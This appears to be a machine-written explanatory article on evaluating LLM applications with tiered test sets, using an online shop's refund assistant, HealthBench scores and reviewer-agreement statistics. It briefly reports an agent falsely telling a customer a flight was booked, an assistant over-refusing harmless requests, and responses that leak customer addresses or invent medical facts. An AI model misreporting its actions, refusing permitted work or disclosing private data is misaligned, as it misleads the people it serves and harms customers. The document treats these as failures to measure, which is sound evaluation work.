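# Tiered test sets for LLM applications: easy, contested and clearly bad cases

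## What a tiered test set is

A tiered test set is a collection of test cases for an application built on a large language model (LLM), sorted into three groups, or tiers. Easy cases have an answer that reviewers agree on and that a working application should almost always get right. Contested cases are ones that informed reviewers still disagree about, even after unclear wording and labelling mistakes are corrected. Each clearly bad case includes a response that would be seriously wrong and that the application must not give. Before running the test, the team sets a separate pass criterion for each tier, which is the rule for deciding whether the results are acceptable.

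Teams use test sets mainly to decide whether a new version of an application can replace the old one. For example, an online shop's refund assistant reads a customer's message, looks up the order, applies the returns policy and can issue refunds. Most requests are routine, and some call for judgement. A few could lead the shop to pay a fraudster or give one customer's address to another.

### How a test works

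A test case is an input to the application together with the criteria for judging the response. For the refund assistant, that might be a customer's message, the order record behind it and a note of what should happen. A trial is one run of the application on one test case, and the grader is whatever decides pass or fail. The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), compares this to a school exam, where the cases are the question paper, perhaps with an answer key, and the grader is the teacher. Some organisations use "task" or "test item", which usually mean the same thing as "test case".

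A grader can be code, a person or another language model, called an LLM judge. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, by the AI company Anthropic, outlines a refund test that uses both code and an LLM judge. Code checks that the assistant verified the customer's identity, refunded no more than 100, sent a confirmation and finished within ten turns of conversation. An LLM judge with written criteria decides whether the assistant showed empathy and explained the outcome clearly. Code suits the factual part because the facts can be checked against the shop's records, which are better evidence than the assistant's own words. Anthropic notes that an agent can tell a customer that a flight is booked when the database contains no reservation.

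*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a set of customer-service tests built on that idea. A language model plays the customer of a fictional shop and talks to the application under test, which can look up and change orders. When the conversation ends, code compares the shop's database with the one correct final state and searches the replies for the information the customer needed. In one task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items. If only the return or the exchange is possible, the customer prefers whichever saves more money. To pass, the application must return the bottle, change nothing else, and mention the two sums 54.04 and 41.64. Yao and colleagues concede that an application can still pass if it breaks the shop's policy by issuing a return without asking the customer to confirm.

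The pass rate is the share of trials that pass. A release gate is a check that a new version must pass before the team puts it into use. Google's *Run evaluations*, on Chrome for Developers, describes a gate in which the team tests each release candidate on 1,000 inputs drawn at random from a pool the candidate has not seen, and does not deploy it if the scores fall below target. IMDA advises teams to set the passing mark before testing, so that nobody moves it after seeing the results.

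### Why the same case can pass once and fail the next time

An LLM writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step the model computes a score for every possible next token, and the software picks one, usually with some randomness, which is controlled by a setting called temperature. At temperature zero the software always picks the token with the top score, so identical messages should in theory get identical replies.

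The same request can get different replies because computers round as they add, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits of the sum. According to *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026), on servers that handle many requests together, the order of addition depends on the shape of the batch. When two tokens nearly tie, a difference in the last digit can swap their ranking, and the rest of the reply may then differ. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) presents an argument from researchers at Thinking Machines Lab that the computation can be perfectly repeatable for any given batch. However, a request can land in a different batch each time, and a tester normally has no control over that.

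Variation between runs is large enough to matter. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task. They set the temperature to zero wherever the model allowed it. Models that could solve a task often failed it on some runs, and the newest models were not reliably more consistent than earlier ones.

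Because a customer gets one reply, not the best of several, Yao and colleagues proposed pass^k, the probability that all k trials of a case succeed. If each trial independently succeeds with probability 0.75, then pass^3 is 0.75³, or about 42%. In their 2024 experiments, OpenAI's GPT-4o solved about 61% of the retail tasks at a single attempt, but its pass^8 was only about 25%. If every task had carried the same 61% chance, pass^8 would have been about 2%. The gap means that the model solved some tasks almost every time and others hardly ever. An average pass rate therefore mixes different kinds of cases, and running several trials per case helps to tell them apart. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), recommends running several trials, within the tester's budget.

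### Product tests and public benchmarks

Most published AI scores come from benchmarks, which put the same questions to many models so that people can compare them. The well-known GPQA Diamond, for example, consists of graduate-level science questions. A product test has a narrower aim. In an example from hamel.dev's practitioners' guide *AI Evals*, the test for an agent that cancels orders checks whether it selected the right order and whether it waited for the cancellation to go through before telling the customer. A high score in graduate science is little help in answering either question. OpenAI's *How evals drive the next chapter in AI for businesses* (2025) makes the same distinction between "frontier evals", which measure models, and "contextual evals", which measure performance in a particular product or workflow.

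The same weakness can also look different once a model is part of a product. A general-purpose model may make up a historical fact, while a customer-service chatbot may invent a refund policy, as the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) notes.

τ-bench falls somewhere between the two kinds of test. It is a public benchmark about returns and exchanges, but the shop is fictional and its rules are simpler than most real ones. A real shop has to write cases for its own policy, and decide for itself how much failure it can live with. IMDA rejects the idea of a universal passing mark on similar grounds, since a medical diagnosis application needs more accuracy than one that answers general customer enquiries.

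### Agreement, difficulty and severity

The tiers depend on three separate properties of a case, although the words "easy", "contested" and "bad" may suggest a single scale.

Agreement is how consistently independent reviewers give the same verdict on a case. A team can measure it by asking people, without running the application. Difficulty is how often systems fail the case, which a team can learn only by running them. NIST, the US standards institute, estimated the difficulty of individual questions from the results of 22 models on three benchmarks. Severity is how much harm a failure would do. Rabanser and colleagues weight violations of low, medium and high severity at 0.25, 0.5 and 1, and average only over the tasks in which a violation occurred. This separates how bad the violations are from how often they happen.

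These properties can vary independently, even in ordinary refund work. Suppose a customer paid partly by gift card, used a discount code and is returning two items out of five. Any two competent clerks would arrive at the same refund, but systems may still get the sum wrong. In the customer-service tests of Rabanser and colleagues, incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violation across all models. Such a case is hard but not contested. A case that tests whether a system reveals a customer's address may be low in difficulty, because a good system may almost never do it, but its severity is high.

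| Tier | Agreement | Difficulty | Severity of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | High | Low for a working system | Usually modest |
| Contested | Low, even after repairs to the case | Depends on whose verdict counts as correct | Varies |
| Clearly bad | High: reviewers reject the named response | May be low or high | High |

Keeping contested cases in a test set goes against common advice. Anthropic holds that two experts working independently should reach the same verdict on a good test case, and that a case that fails this standard needs refinement. Yao and colleagues rewrote their simulated customers' instructions until they were confident that each task had only one possible outcome. This approach is clearly right for cases that contain errors, and errors are common. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of τ-bench's original 50 airline tasks because an outside check had found errors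 in the other 24. But some disagreement remains however much a case is rewritten, because the shop's policy leaves room for it, and customers will send those requests whether or not the test set includes them.

Dividing a test set by kind of input can look similar to tiering it. For an example application that writes company mottos, Chrome for Developers suggests 30 inputs: 8 clean ones, 16 "edge cases" such as typos or missing context, and 6 hostile ones. The target is a perfect score on all 30. The edge cases are difficult for the application, but the team has already decided what should happen in each.

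### One refund request from each tier

Suppose the shop refunds unused goods within 30 days, allows exceptions "in exceptional circumstances", and forbids staff to discuss an order with anyone but the account holder.

One easy case is a request to refund an unopened kettle bought nine days ago, which every reviewer would grant. It tests whether the basic function works, and a failure suggests a fault, perhaps in the order lookup or the counting of days.

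Another customer asks to return a coat on day 34, explaining that she was in hospital but offering no proof. Reviewers who have read the same policy and message would disagree about what to do. Some would refund her because a hospital stay is just what the exception is for, while others would refuse because anyone could claim an exception that needs no evidence. Here it makes more sense to ask whether the response is defensible, meaning that it rests on the policy and treats the customer's circumstances honestly.

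In the clearly bad case, someone who cannot pass the identity check asks where a parcel on another person's account was delivered. The only forbidden response is disclosing the address. The assistant passes if it refuses, asks for identification or hands the conversation to a member of staff. Because the assistant must never disclose the address, a single trial is not enough. An assistant that leaks it in one trial out of a hundred will still pass a single trial 99% of the time. Singapore AISI advises testers to identify failures that are unacceptable regardless of overall performance, and to fix and retest until they are resolved. Testers may have to write these cases themselves, because they seldom occur in ordinary traffic. OpenAI recommends inventing cases that are rare but serious if the assistant gets them wrong.

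No tier is safe to use alone. An assistant that refused every request would pass all the clearly bad cases. Only the easy cases, such as a customer asking to return a kettle, would expose its over-refusal, or habit of declining harmless requests. Anthropic met a similar problem when it tested web search in its chatbot, so it built some cases where the model should search and others where it should not.

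### When the items are finished outputs

The same three labels can also apply when each test item is a finished text to be judged. In content moderation, for example, the item is a post or a chatbot's reply, and the test evaluates the moderator, whether a person or a program. "Clearly bad" then means that everyone rejects the text itself, and the moderator fails by letting it through.

Chrome for Developers' *Design your evaluations* gives small examples from the motto-writing application. For a cosy late-night café, nobody would approve the motto "Go away loser, we're busy". "Beans for maximum productivity" is also listed as faulty because it is too cold for the brand, but the café's audience includes students and a reviewer could reasonably defend it. Even toxicity involves judgement, according to Chrome for Developers' *Your mental model for AI testing*, so a moderation set needs contested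 items as well as obvious ones. In the refund assistant's test set, by contrast, the items are customers' requests, and "clearly bad" refers to what the assistant must not do in reply.

### A refund assistant with 500 test cases

In an invented example, an online shop has 500 test cases for its refund assistant: 300 easy, 100 contested and 100 clearly bad. The clearly bad cases cover responses such as revealing another customer's data or paying a refund that an explicit rule forbids. Five reviewers judged every case separately. They split three to two on 60 of the contested cases and four to one on the other 40.

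The shop is choosing between two versions of the assistant, A and B, and runs each once on every case. For now, it scores a contested case against the majority verdict, so a version that sides with two reviewers against three fails the case. This is debatable because it treats a narrow split as settled.

| Tier | Cases | Version A passes | Version B passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 300 | 297 (99%) | 288 (96%) |
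| Contested | 100 | 54 (54%) | 70 (70%) |
| Clearly bad | 100 | 99 (99%) | 92 (92%) |

Both versions pass 450 of the 500 cases. Version B agrees with the majority more often on the contested requests, but it fails four times as many easy cases as version A and gives a forbidden response in eight cases, compared with one for version A.

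## What a single overall score hides

Versions A and B of the refund assistant both score 90% overall, but B gives eight times as many forbidden responses. Someone who saw only the overall score could reasonably release either one.

### How gains in one tier pay for losses in another

An overall pass rate counts every case equally. Version B passes 9 fewer easy cases and 7 fewer clearly bad cases than version A, but 16 more contested ones, so their totals are the same. In that total, a pass for agreeing with three of five reviewers about a late return offsets a failure for giving a stranger a customer's address.

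The trade is worse than it looks from the numbers, because B's gains are the least certain part of the result. Where the reviewers split three to two, the "correct" answer would reverse if one reviewer in the majority changed their mind, whereas nobody disputes that the forbidden responses are wrong.

### The effect of the mix

The overall score also depends on how many cases of each kind the team happened to write. It is a weighted average, in which each tier's pass rate counts in proportion to that tier's share of the test set. For version A:

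0.60 × 99% + 0.20 × 54% + 0.20 × 99% = 90.0%

Suppose the team then adds contested cases until the shares are 50%, 30% and 20%. If A's pass rate on each tier stays the same, its total drops to 85.5%, and anyone comparing the two reports would wrongly conclude that the assistant had gotten worse.

The mix can even decide which version wins:

| Easy / contested / clearly bad | Version A | Version B |
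|---|---|---|
| 70% / 10% / 20% | 94.5% | 92.6% |
| 60% / 20% / 20% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| 50% / 30% / 20% | 85.5% | 87.4% |
| One third each | 84.0% | 86.0% |

Public benchmarks have the same problem. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) pooled questions from many benchmarks and found that the ranking of open-weight models changed with the mix of questions. It also measured the profile gap between pairs of models, which is the average difference in their accuracy across categories. Some pairs with similar totals had quite different profiles. The profile gap between versions A and B is (3 + 16 + 7) / 3, or about 8.7 points, although their totals are identical.

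If the test set copies the mix of real traffic, the overall score estimates how often customers will get an acceptable response, but rare cases have little effect on it. If 90% of real requests were easy, 9% contested and 1% clearly bad, A would score 95.0% and B 93.6%, and forbidden responses would account for only 0.07 points of the 1.4-point difference. Yet over 100,000 requests in this mix, B would give about 80 forbidden responses and A about 10.

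### HealthBench and its subsets

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, is the main published example of a test that reports its parts separately. OpenAI and 262 doctors from 60 countries created its 5,000 health conversations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. The doctors also wrote the criteria for judging the replies. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which compares HealthBench with its own Chinese medical benchmark, reports 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation. Each criterion carries points, positive for things a reply should do and negative for things it should not. An LLM judge decides which criteria the reply meets, and the score is the points earned divided by the most a reply could earn.

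OpenAI also released two subsets. The Consensus subset uses only 34 criteria, for behaviours on which the doctors strongly agreed, and *RubricsTree* (2026) gives emergency referral and avoiding unsafe advice as examples. A conversation belongs to this subset if at least one positive criterion of this kind applies to it, which leaves 3,671 conversations, according to *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025). The Hard subset consists of 1,000 conversations that the leading models of the time handled especially badly. Some conversations are in both subsets.

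OpenAI's GPT-5 release charts show how differently one model can score on each. The last column, from a companion OpenAI chart, covers the part of Consensus that tests whether a model properly warns users in situations that may be urgent.

| Model | Full set | Hard | Consensus | Errors in urgent cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.0 | 0.0 | 88.7 | 20.6% |
| o1 | 41.8 | 7.9 | 91.5 | 18.5% |
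| o4-mini | 50.1 | 17.5 | 91.8 | 11.2% |
| o3 | 59.8 | 31.6 | 92.8 | 3.4% |
| GPT-5 thinking-mini | 64.1 | 40.3 | 96.5 | 1.4% |
| GPT-5 thinking | 67.2 | 46.2 | 95.7 | 0.4% |

GPT-4o scores 32.0, 0.0 or 88.7 depending on which cases and criteria count. A reply can score below zero if it breaks enough negative criteria, and the scoring method raises a negative average to zero, so 0.0 does not mean that every reply was worthless. The Hard scores are also low partly because OpenAI chose conversations that models did badly on.

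Two real models resemble the invented versions A and B. In OpenAI's charts for its open-weight models, gpt-oss-20b scores 42.5 on the full set and o1 scores 41.8, so the smaller open model looks slightly better. But on Consensus, gpt-oss-20b scores 82.6 and o1 scores 91.5, so the open model falls short about twice as often on the behaviours that doctors agreed were important.

A subset score is also an average, so it can hide differences too. On Consensus, o1 and o4-mini score nearly the same, but o1 makes far more errors in urgent cases. GPT-5 thinking-mini beats the larger GPT-5 thinking on Consensus overall, but its error rate in urgent cases is more than three times as high. Similarly, two versions could get similar scores on a shop's clearly bad tier even if one mostly paid forbidden refunds and the other mostly leaked addresses.

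The name "Consensus" can also mislead. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 doctors' judgements of whether a reply met one of the 34 criteria. Usually two doctors judged each combination of reply and criterion, and they disagreed on 22.5% of the combinations overall and 25.8% of those about emergency referrals. So doctors can agree that a reply should recommend urgent care when it is needed, and still disagree about whether a particular reply did so adequately. The doctors mostly agreed about very good and very bad replies and split over those in between, but part of this pattern is automatic, because the study measured a reply's quality by the same votes.

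### Averages over repeated runs

OpenAI also measured how bad a model's worst reply can be. In a worst-of-n test, the model answers each question n times, and the result is the average of the lowest score on each question. This is roughly the equivalent of pass^k for graded scores instead of pass-or-fail cases. The news site TechRound reported that with 16 answers per question, the worst could score a third below the average. A model that averaged 60 would then drop to about 40.

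A similar drop appears in *PhysicianBench* (2026), which tests AI agents on clinical tasks in electronic health records. GPT-5.5 completed 46.3% of tasks on average, but it completed less than a third of them in all three runs. Its results also varied by specialty, from nearly 60% in endocrinology to 29.2% in nephrology and urology, the only one of the eight specialty groups where another model did better.

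An average failure rate does not identify which cases are likely to fail, either. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) looked at prompts that had produced no failures in a few runs and found that some failed when run many more times. The text of a prompt helped predict which ones would, so a team can use its extra runs on the prompts most likely to fail. Each of Version A's 99 passes on the clearly bad tier comes from a single run, so some of those cases may also fail if run again.

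### The newest scores

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives GPT-6 Astra 58.3 on the full set, 36.6 on Hard and 95.5 on Consensus. OpenAI corrected these figures on September 22 after finding that it had set up the earlier tests wrongly. They are adjusted for reply length, so they are not directly comparable with the table above. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 57.0, 33.1 and 95.5 on the same basis. The overall gain of 1.3 points combines a 3.5-point gain on Hard with no change on Consensus.

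All five models in the system card score between 95.1 and 95.6 on Consensus. OpenAI thinks HealthBench is approaching a "noise ceiling", where differences between the best models' scores come more from noise than from the models themselves. It now recommends HealthBench Professional, a newer test based on clinicians' work, where Astra scores 64.7 and GPT-5.6 Sol 60.5.

### Groups that nobody has labelled

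A team can only report results separately for groups it knows about. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) named the problem of unrecognised groups within the data "hidden stratification". Their most striking example was a model for detecting pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, on chest X-rays. They measured it by AUC, the probability that the model gives a random X-ray with the condition a higher score than a random one without it. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

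The model's AUC for detecting pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) was 0.87 overall, but 0.94 for patients with a chest drain and only 0.77 for those without. A chest drain is the usual treatment, so the model did best on patients whom doctors had already diagnosed and treated. These patients dominated the overall result because 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set had drains. A hospital that bought the model based on its overall score would have overestimated its performance on untreated patients, who most needed it because an untreated collapsed lung can kill.

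Oakden-Rayner and colleagues discovered this through what they call error auditing, in which a radiologist reviewed the model's mistakes and noticed that many of the missed cases had no drain. They also labelled subgroups in advance and found that a hip-fracture model caught 98.1% of fractures overall but 90.0% of subtle ones. Finally, they used software to group similar images and compared the groups' error rates. On the chest X-rays, drains appeared in 17% of the high-error group and 84% of the low-error group. The same technique produced no useful separation in a set of bone and joint X-rays.

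Tiers are labels assigned in advance, so they miss any group of cases that nobody thought to label. Someone still has to read the failures. For example, if most of version B's 12 failed easy cases involved gift cards, the 96% pass rate would hide a fault in one specific function.

Researchers have since looked for such groups in tests of language models. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (2025) used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into many concepts, to break down benchmark scores by concept for five open models. This can show where a model does badly and which concepts the benchmark hardly tests. Gaps in the benchmark's coverage are harder to spot than low scores because there may be no failures to read. Leaderboards still rarely publish results by subgroup, according to the survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large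 Language Models* (2026).

*The Flaw of Averages* (2025) suggests publishing a second number, Harmony, which is high when the total fairly represents performance across the parts of a benchmark. Readers could then see when a total came mainly from a few strong areas. Harmony would be a poor guide to the refund assistant, though, because it doesn't account for how much harm a failure does. Version B's pass rates are more even than A's (70% to 96%, compared with 54% to 99%), but B leaks more addresses.

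### The case for one number

A single score is still useful because it puts any number of versions in order. Three scores may not, since version A can be better on two tiers and version B on the third. A single score is also easy to explain to people who do not work on the product. Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar accept in their hamel.dev guide that people in an organisation may ask for one.

The statistical argument is more serious. One changed verdict among 500 cases moves the pass rate by 0.2 points, but one among 20 moves it by 5 points. A team that divides its test set into 25 groups of 20 will usually see some group get worse, even if the assistant has not changed. Small groups can also look too good. Version B gives a forbidden response in 8% of clearly bad cases, but it would pass a test of 20 such cases without a failure about 19% of the time. In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI warns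 that its usual method can understate the uncertainty on very small sets, especially when a pass rate is close to 0% or 100%. Pass rates on easy and clearly bad cases should be close to those extremes.

Subset scores can also be more sensitive to how a test is run. Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, the documentation for an open-source version of the benchmark, describes rerunning the test with 250 cases and a different LLM judge. On the full benchmark, o1 scored 0.398, close to the original 0.42, but its Hard score was 0.18, up from 0.08, and its error rate on Consensus was about 20%, up from 8%.

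These arguments support keeping the groups few and large, but not dropping them. Combining the tiers adds no evidence about forbidden responses, because the other 400 cases do not test for them. With 100 clearly bad cases, the difference between A and B is already hard to explain by chance. If both versions were equally likely to fail, nine failures would split eight to one, or more unevenly, only about 4% of the time.

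### The pass-all rate

When each case has several checks, hamel.dev suggests a simple overall measure, the "pass all" rate, which is the share of cases that pass every check. Suppose a refund has to be for the right amount, go to the right customer, follow the returns policy and come with a confirmation. If the assistant passes each check 95% of the time, and the failures are unrelated, it will get all four right in only about 81% of cases. The average over the checks would still be 95%, which hides the fact that the assistant gets something wrong for nearly one customer in five.

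*ClinConsensus* uses a less strict version of this idea. Each of its cases has 30 criteria, and a reply that meets too few of them gets no credit.

With a pass-all rate, a good result on one check can't make up for a bad result on another in the same case, but good results on some cases can still make up for bad results on others. Versions A and B could each have a pass-all rate of 90% with the same failures as before. The pass-all rate also counts a missing confirmation email the same as a refund to the wrong person.

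For this reason, hamel.dev also suggests grouping checks by how serious a failure would be, with one pass-all rate for checks whose failure should block a release and another for checks whose failure the team can tolerate. This fits well with tiers, which group cases rather than checks, because a serious failure can happen even in an easy case. For example, an assistant that correctly refunds the kettle and then reads out another customer's address has failed a release-blocking check, even though nobody wrote that case to test for privacy.

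### What weighting can and cannot repair

A team can also keep a single score and make serious failures count for more. Suppose it deducts 1 point for each failed easy or contested case and 5 points for each forbidden response. Version A loses 3 + 46 + 5 = 54 points, and version B loses 12 + 30 + 40 = 82. The weighted score correctly ranks A above B, whereas their unweighted scores were equal.

But it still lets a version offset forbidden responses with better results on contested cases, only at a different rate. For example, a version C that fails 3 easy cases and 11 contested ones and gives 8 forbidden responses would lose 54 points, the same as A. It matches A because it sides with the majority on 35 more contested cases, even though it is as likely as B to reveal an address.

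HealthBench's points work similarly. In a worked example from Inspect Evals, a woman with diabetes is nervous about starting insulin. A reply can earn 22 points: 5 for explaining why doctors prescribe insulin, 7 for safety monitoring, 6 for addressing her fear of needles and 4 for telling her to consult her doctor about doses. It loses 8 points for making up clinical information. A reply that met all four criteria but also invented a medical fact would score 14 out of 22, or 64%, while a truthful reply that left out the reason for insulin and the fear of needles would score 50%.

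Small choices in the scoring formula can also change how models rank. In the GPT-6 Astra system card, GPT-5.5 has the higher raw score on the full HealthBench, 58.4 to Astra's 56.9. OpenAI then subtracts 2.99 points for every 500 characters by which the average reply exceeds 2,000, and adds points at the same rate for shorter replies. After the adjustment, Astra leads 58.3 to 56.5. The adjustment is sensible because long replies have more chances to earn points without being more useful. OpenAI publishes both scores, so readers can see how much the adjustment matters.

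A weighted score is harder to interpret without its component scores. The guide on hamel.dev advises against complicated weighted scores because a rise from 3.2 to 3.7 is pleasant to report but does not show what has improved for users.

The shop could keep raising the penalty for a forbidden response. Above 400 points, one such response would outweigh all the other cases in the test set combined. The score would then be little more than a count of forbidden responses, with the other cases breaking ties. It would rank A above B, but the shop would still have to decide whether A's one forbidden response was acceptable.

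## Collecting cases and sorting them into tiers

A team that puts a case in the wrong tier will judge it by the wrong pass criterion. It might block a release over a debatable late return, or treat a leaked address as a matter of opinion. To avoid this, the team assigns tiers only after it has collected cases from several sources, had reviewers judge each one separately, repaired the faulty ones and run the assistant on them to learn which are difficult.

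### Where the cases come from

Logs of real conversations show what customers ask for and how they phrase it. In their hamel.dev guide, Husain and Shankar advise starting with about 100 varied conversations and reading at least 30 of them before letting an AI agent suggest problems. The team stops when new conversations reveal no new kinds of failure.

A random draw is the fairest sample of the records, but a small one will often miss rare events. If one request in 1,000 is an attempt to send a refund to someone else's card, a random draw of 300 requests has a 74% chance of containing none. The team can also search for signs of trouble, such as unusually long conversations, repeated attempts or negative feedback. But these searches mostly find problems the team already has in mind, so Husain and Shankar keep some random conversations in every batch.

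Records also contain nothing about services the assistant does not offer yet. They are full of personal details, which the team has to remove before reusing a conversation. Redaction software misses some of these details, and careless editing can remove what made a case worth keeping, such as a mismatch between the name on the account and the name on the card.

Known failures are quicker to collect. Anthropic says 20 to 50 simple cases drawn from real failures are a good start, and suggests looking in the bug tracker and the support queue. But few users report problems, and those who do tend to report severe ones and rarely explain what went wrong. Some errors produce no complaints. For example, a customer who is refunded too much has little reason to write in.

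For rare events, the team has to write cases itself or generate them with a language model. Husain and Shankar first list the ways requests can vary, because asking a model for "test questions" tends to produce generic, repetitive ones. For the refund assistant, these might be the reason for the return, the payment method and the result of the identity check. The team writes about 20 combinations by hand, such as "damaged on arrival, paid partly by gift card, identity not confirmed". A model then proposes more combinations, and a separate prompt turns each one into a customer's message.

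Synthetic cases don't show how common a problem is, and they can miss the oddities of a specialised field. Yan (2025), in *Product Evals in Three Simple Steps*, warns that when a strong model writes faulty outputs on purpose, the faults are often too exaggerated or too subtle to resemble real ones. Invented customers can be unrealistic in the same way, and a made-up fraudster may announce the fraud in the first sentence. The team should therefore compare synthetic cases with real ones as soon as it has some.

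### Having reviewers judge each case separately

Each reviewer should see what the assistant would see. For the refund assistant, this is the customer's message, the order record and the policy. The reviewer writes down what the assistant should do, any response it must not give, how much harm that response would cause, and a one-sentence reason. Reviewers work alone at this stage because a vote cast after a senior colleague has spoken adds little information.

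A small pilot catches many problems with little effort. In *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026), the researchers used about 50 pilot samples to find gaps in their guidelines, answered the annotators' questions and revised the guidelines. Five people then labelled each sample independently. A pilot also helps reviewers find out what they care about. Husain and Shankar note that people's standards change as they read real outputs, and recommend waiting until reviewers have read some before setting detailed criteria. For example, a reviewer may realise only after reading several conversations that the assistant follows the policy on handing customers to staff but makes the process infuriating.

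The shop's five reviewers each have 500 cases to judge, and they should spread the work over more than one sitting. Yan reports that after hundreds of samples, tired annotators can miss up to half of the defects.

Replacing the reviewers with a panel of language models would be cheaper, but models tend to make the same mistakes. Kohli, in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine leading models from seven families on questions that had each been labelled by 100 people. Together, the nine models supplied about as much information as two independent votes. A unanimous panel of models is therefore much weaker evidence of agreement than it seems.

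### Agreement across the whole set

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of cases on which two reviewers give the same verdict. But two people who granted nearly every refund without reading the requests would agree most of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance.

Suppose two reviewers judge 100 requests. Both grant 60, both refuse 20, and they differ on 20, with each reviewer the more generous one in 10 of these. They agree on 80% of the requests. Each grants 70% overall, so if they had voted at random at that rate, both would have granted 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% and both would have refused 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%, for a total of 58%. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most it could have been:

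(0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.52

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Kappa depends heavily on how lopsided the verdicts are. If the two reviewers had both granted 78 requests and both refused 2, they would still agree on 80%, but the agreement expected by chance would be 79%, so kappa would be only 0.05. A test set in which most requests deserve a refund can therefore have a low kappa even though reviewers seldom differ, so it makes sense to report both kappa and percent agreement.

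No firm line separates good kappa values from bad ones. Yan calls 0.4 to 0.6 "substantial" and anything above 0.7 excellent, but often sees values as low as 0.2 or 0.3 between human annotators. In *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation*, Pall (2026) had two people check 62 model answers on which two LLM judges had disagreed. The two people gave the same verdict on 51 answers (82%), with a kappa of 0.65.

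Cohen's kappa compares two reviewers. For larger panels, researchers often use Krippendorff's alpha, which also works when some votes are missing or when the verdicts are ratings on a scale. Alpha is 1 minus the observed disagreement divided by the disagreement expected by chance. In the shop's test set, 60 contested cases split three to two, so 6 of the 10 possible pairs of reviewers disagree on each. The other 40 contested cases split four to one, so 4 of the 10 pairs disagree. If the reviewers are unanimous on the remaining 400 cases and half of all votes are for granting the request, the observed disagreement is (60 × 0.6 + 40 × 0.4) / 500 = 10.4%, against about 50% by chance, and alpha is 0.79.

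On the 100 contested cases alone, alpha is about −0.04, so the reviewers agree no more often than they would by chance, even though most people would be happy with the overall figure of 0.79. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in three sets of human ratings of software work. For summaries of computer code, alpha was between 0.50 and 0.75 overall but fell to around zero or below on the most disputed summaries, which made up at most 12% of the set. In another set, six people used a scale from 0 to 4 to rate the notes that programmers attach to their changes, and their ratings were at least two points apart on nearly half of the notes.

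An agreement figure for the whole set can show that the instructions need work, but sorting cases into tiers requires knowing how the reviewers split on each one. He and colleagues measure this with "majority agreement", the share of reviewers whose score matches the panel's median or most common score. With five reviewers and two possible verdicts, it can only be 100%, 80% or 60%.

### What five votes can and cannot show

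The split among reviewers on a single case is only a rough guide to whether the case is contested. Suppose every informed person would agree on a case, but each of five reviewers independently slips 5% of the time, perhaps by misreading a date. The chance that none of them slips is 0.95⁵, or 77%, so the case will look disputed 23% of the time. If informed people instead divide 70 to 30 on a case, five reviewers chosen at random will all vote the same way with probability 0.7⁵ + 0.3⁵, or 17%, and the case will look settled.

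| Split among five reviewers | Settled case, 5% slips | Case that divides people 70 to 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 77% | 17% |
| 4 to 1 | 20% | 39% |
| 3 to 2 | 2% | 44% |

These figures assume that reviewers make mistakes independently. If all five learned the policy from the same faulty training slide, they could all make the same mistake.

A four-to-one split is the hardest to interpret. In a set with 400 settled cases and 100 that divide people 70 to 30, the first round of voting would produce about 120 four-to-one splits, about two thirds of them caused by slips. It would also produce about 53 three-to-two splits, only 9 of them caused by slips. A four-to-one split is therefore a reason to look at the case again, while a three-to-two split is fairly strong evidence of a real dispute.

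One way to recheck a case that split reviewers four to one is to ask more people, say ten new reviewers. If the dissenter made a mistake, there is about a 9% chance that two or more of the ten will agree with them. If 30% of informed people share the dissenter's view, the chance is about 85%.

Korn and Welty (2026) argue in *Building better AI benchmarks* that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few, and that capturing the range of opinion often takes more than ten. Their advice is based on *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025), which simulated many ways to distribute a fixed number of ratings across items and raters. Adding items usually helped more than adding raters when the goal was to check a model against the majority vote, but more raters per item worked better for comparing the full spread of opinion. With the right balance, about 1,000 ratings could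 be enough to compare two models reliably.

Those simulations may underestimate how many raters are needed. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) accounted for habits that each rater carries from one item to the next, such as general strictness. In one analysis of chatbot-safety ratings, this raised the best number of raters per item from 40 to 100.

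Few shops have or need 100 qualified reviewers. Both studies were about comparing models reliably, whereas the shop only needs to sort its cases. It can collect five votes on every case, 2,500 in total, and then add more votes only for the doubtful ones.

### Finding out why reviewers disagree

The split does not explain itself. Nor do agreement coefficients, since a low value can result from mistakes, unclear guidelines or real differences of opinion, as *Beyond Black-Box Labels* (2026) points out. The reviewers' written reasons are more useful here. For the refund assistant, they might reveal any of these causes:

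| Cause of the split | Example | What the team does |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear task | One reviewer judged the refund, another the politeness of the reply | Rewrites the question |
| Missing policy | The policy covers "unused" goods but does not mention opened boxes of tea | Asks the policy's owner for a rule |
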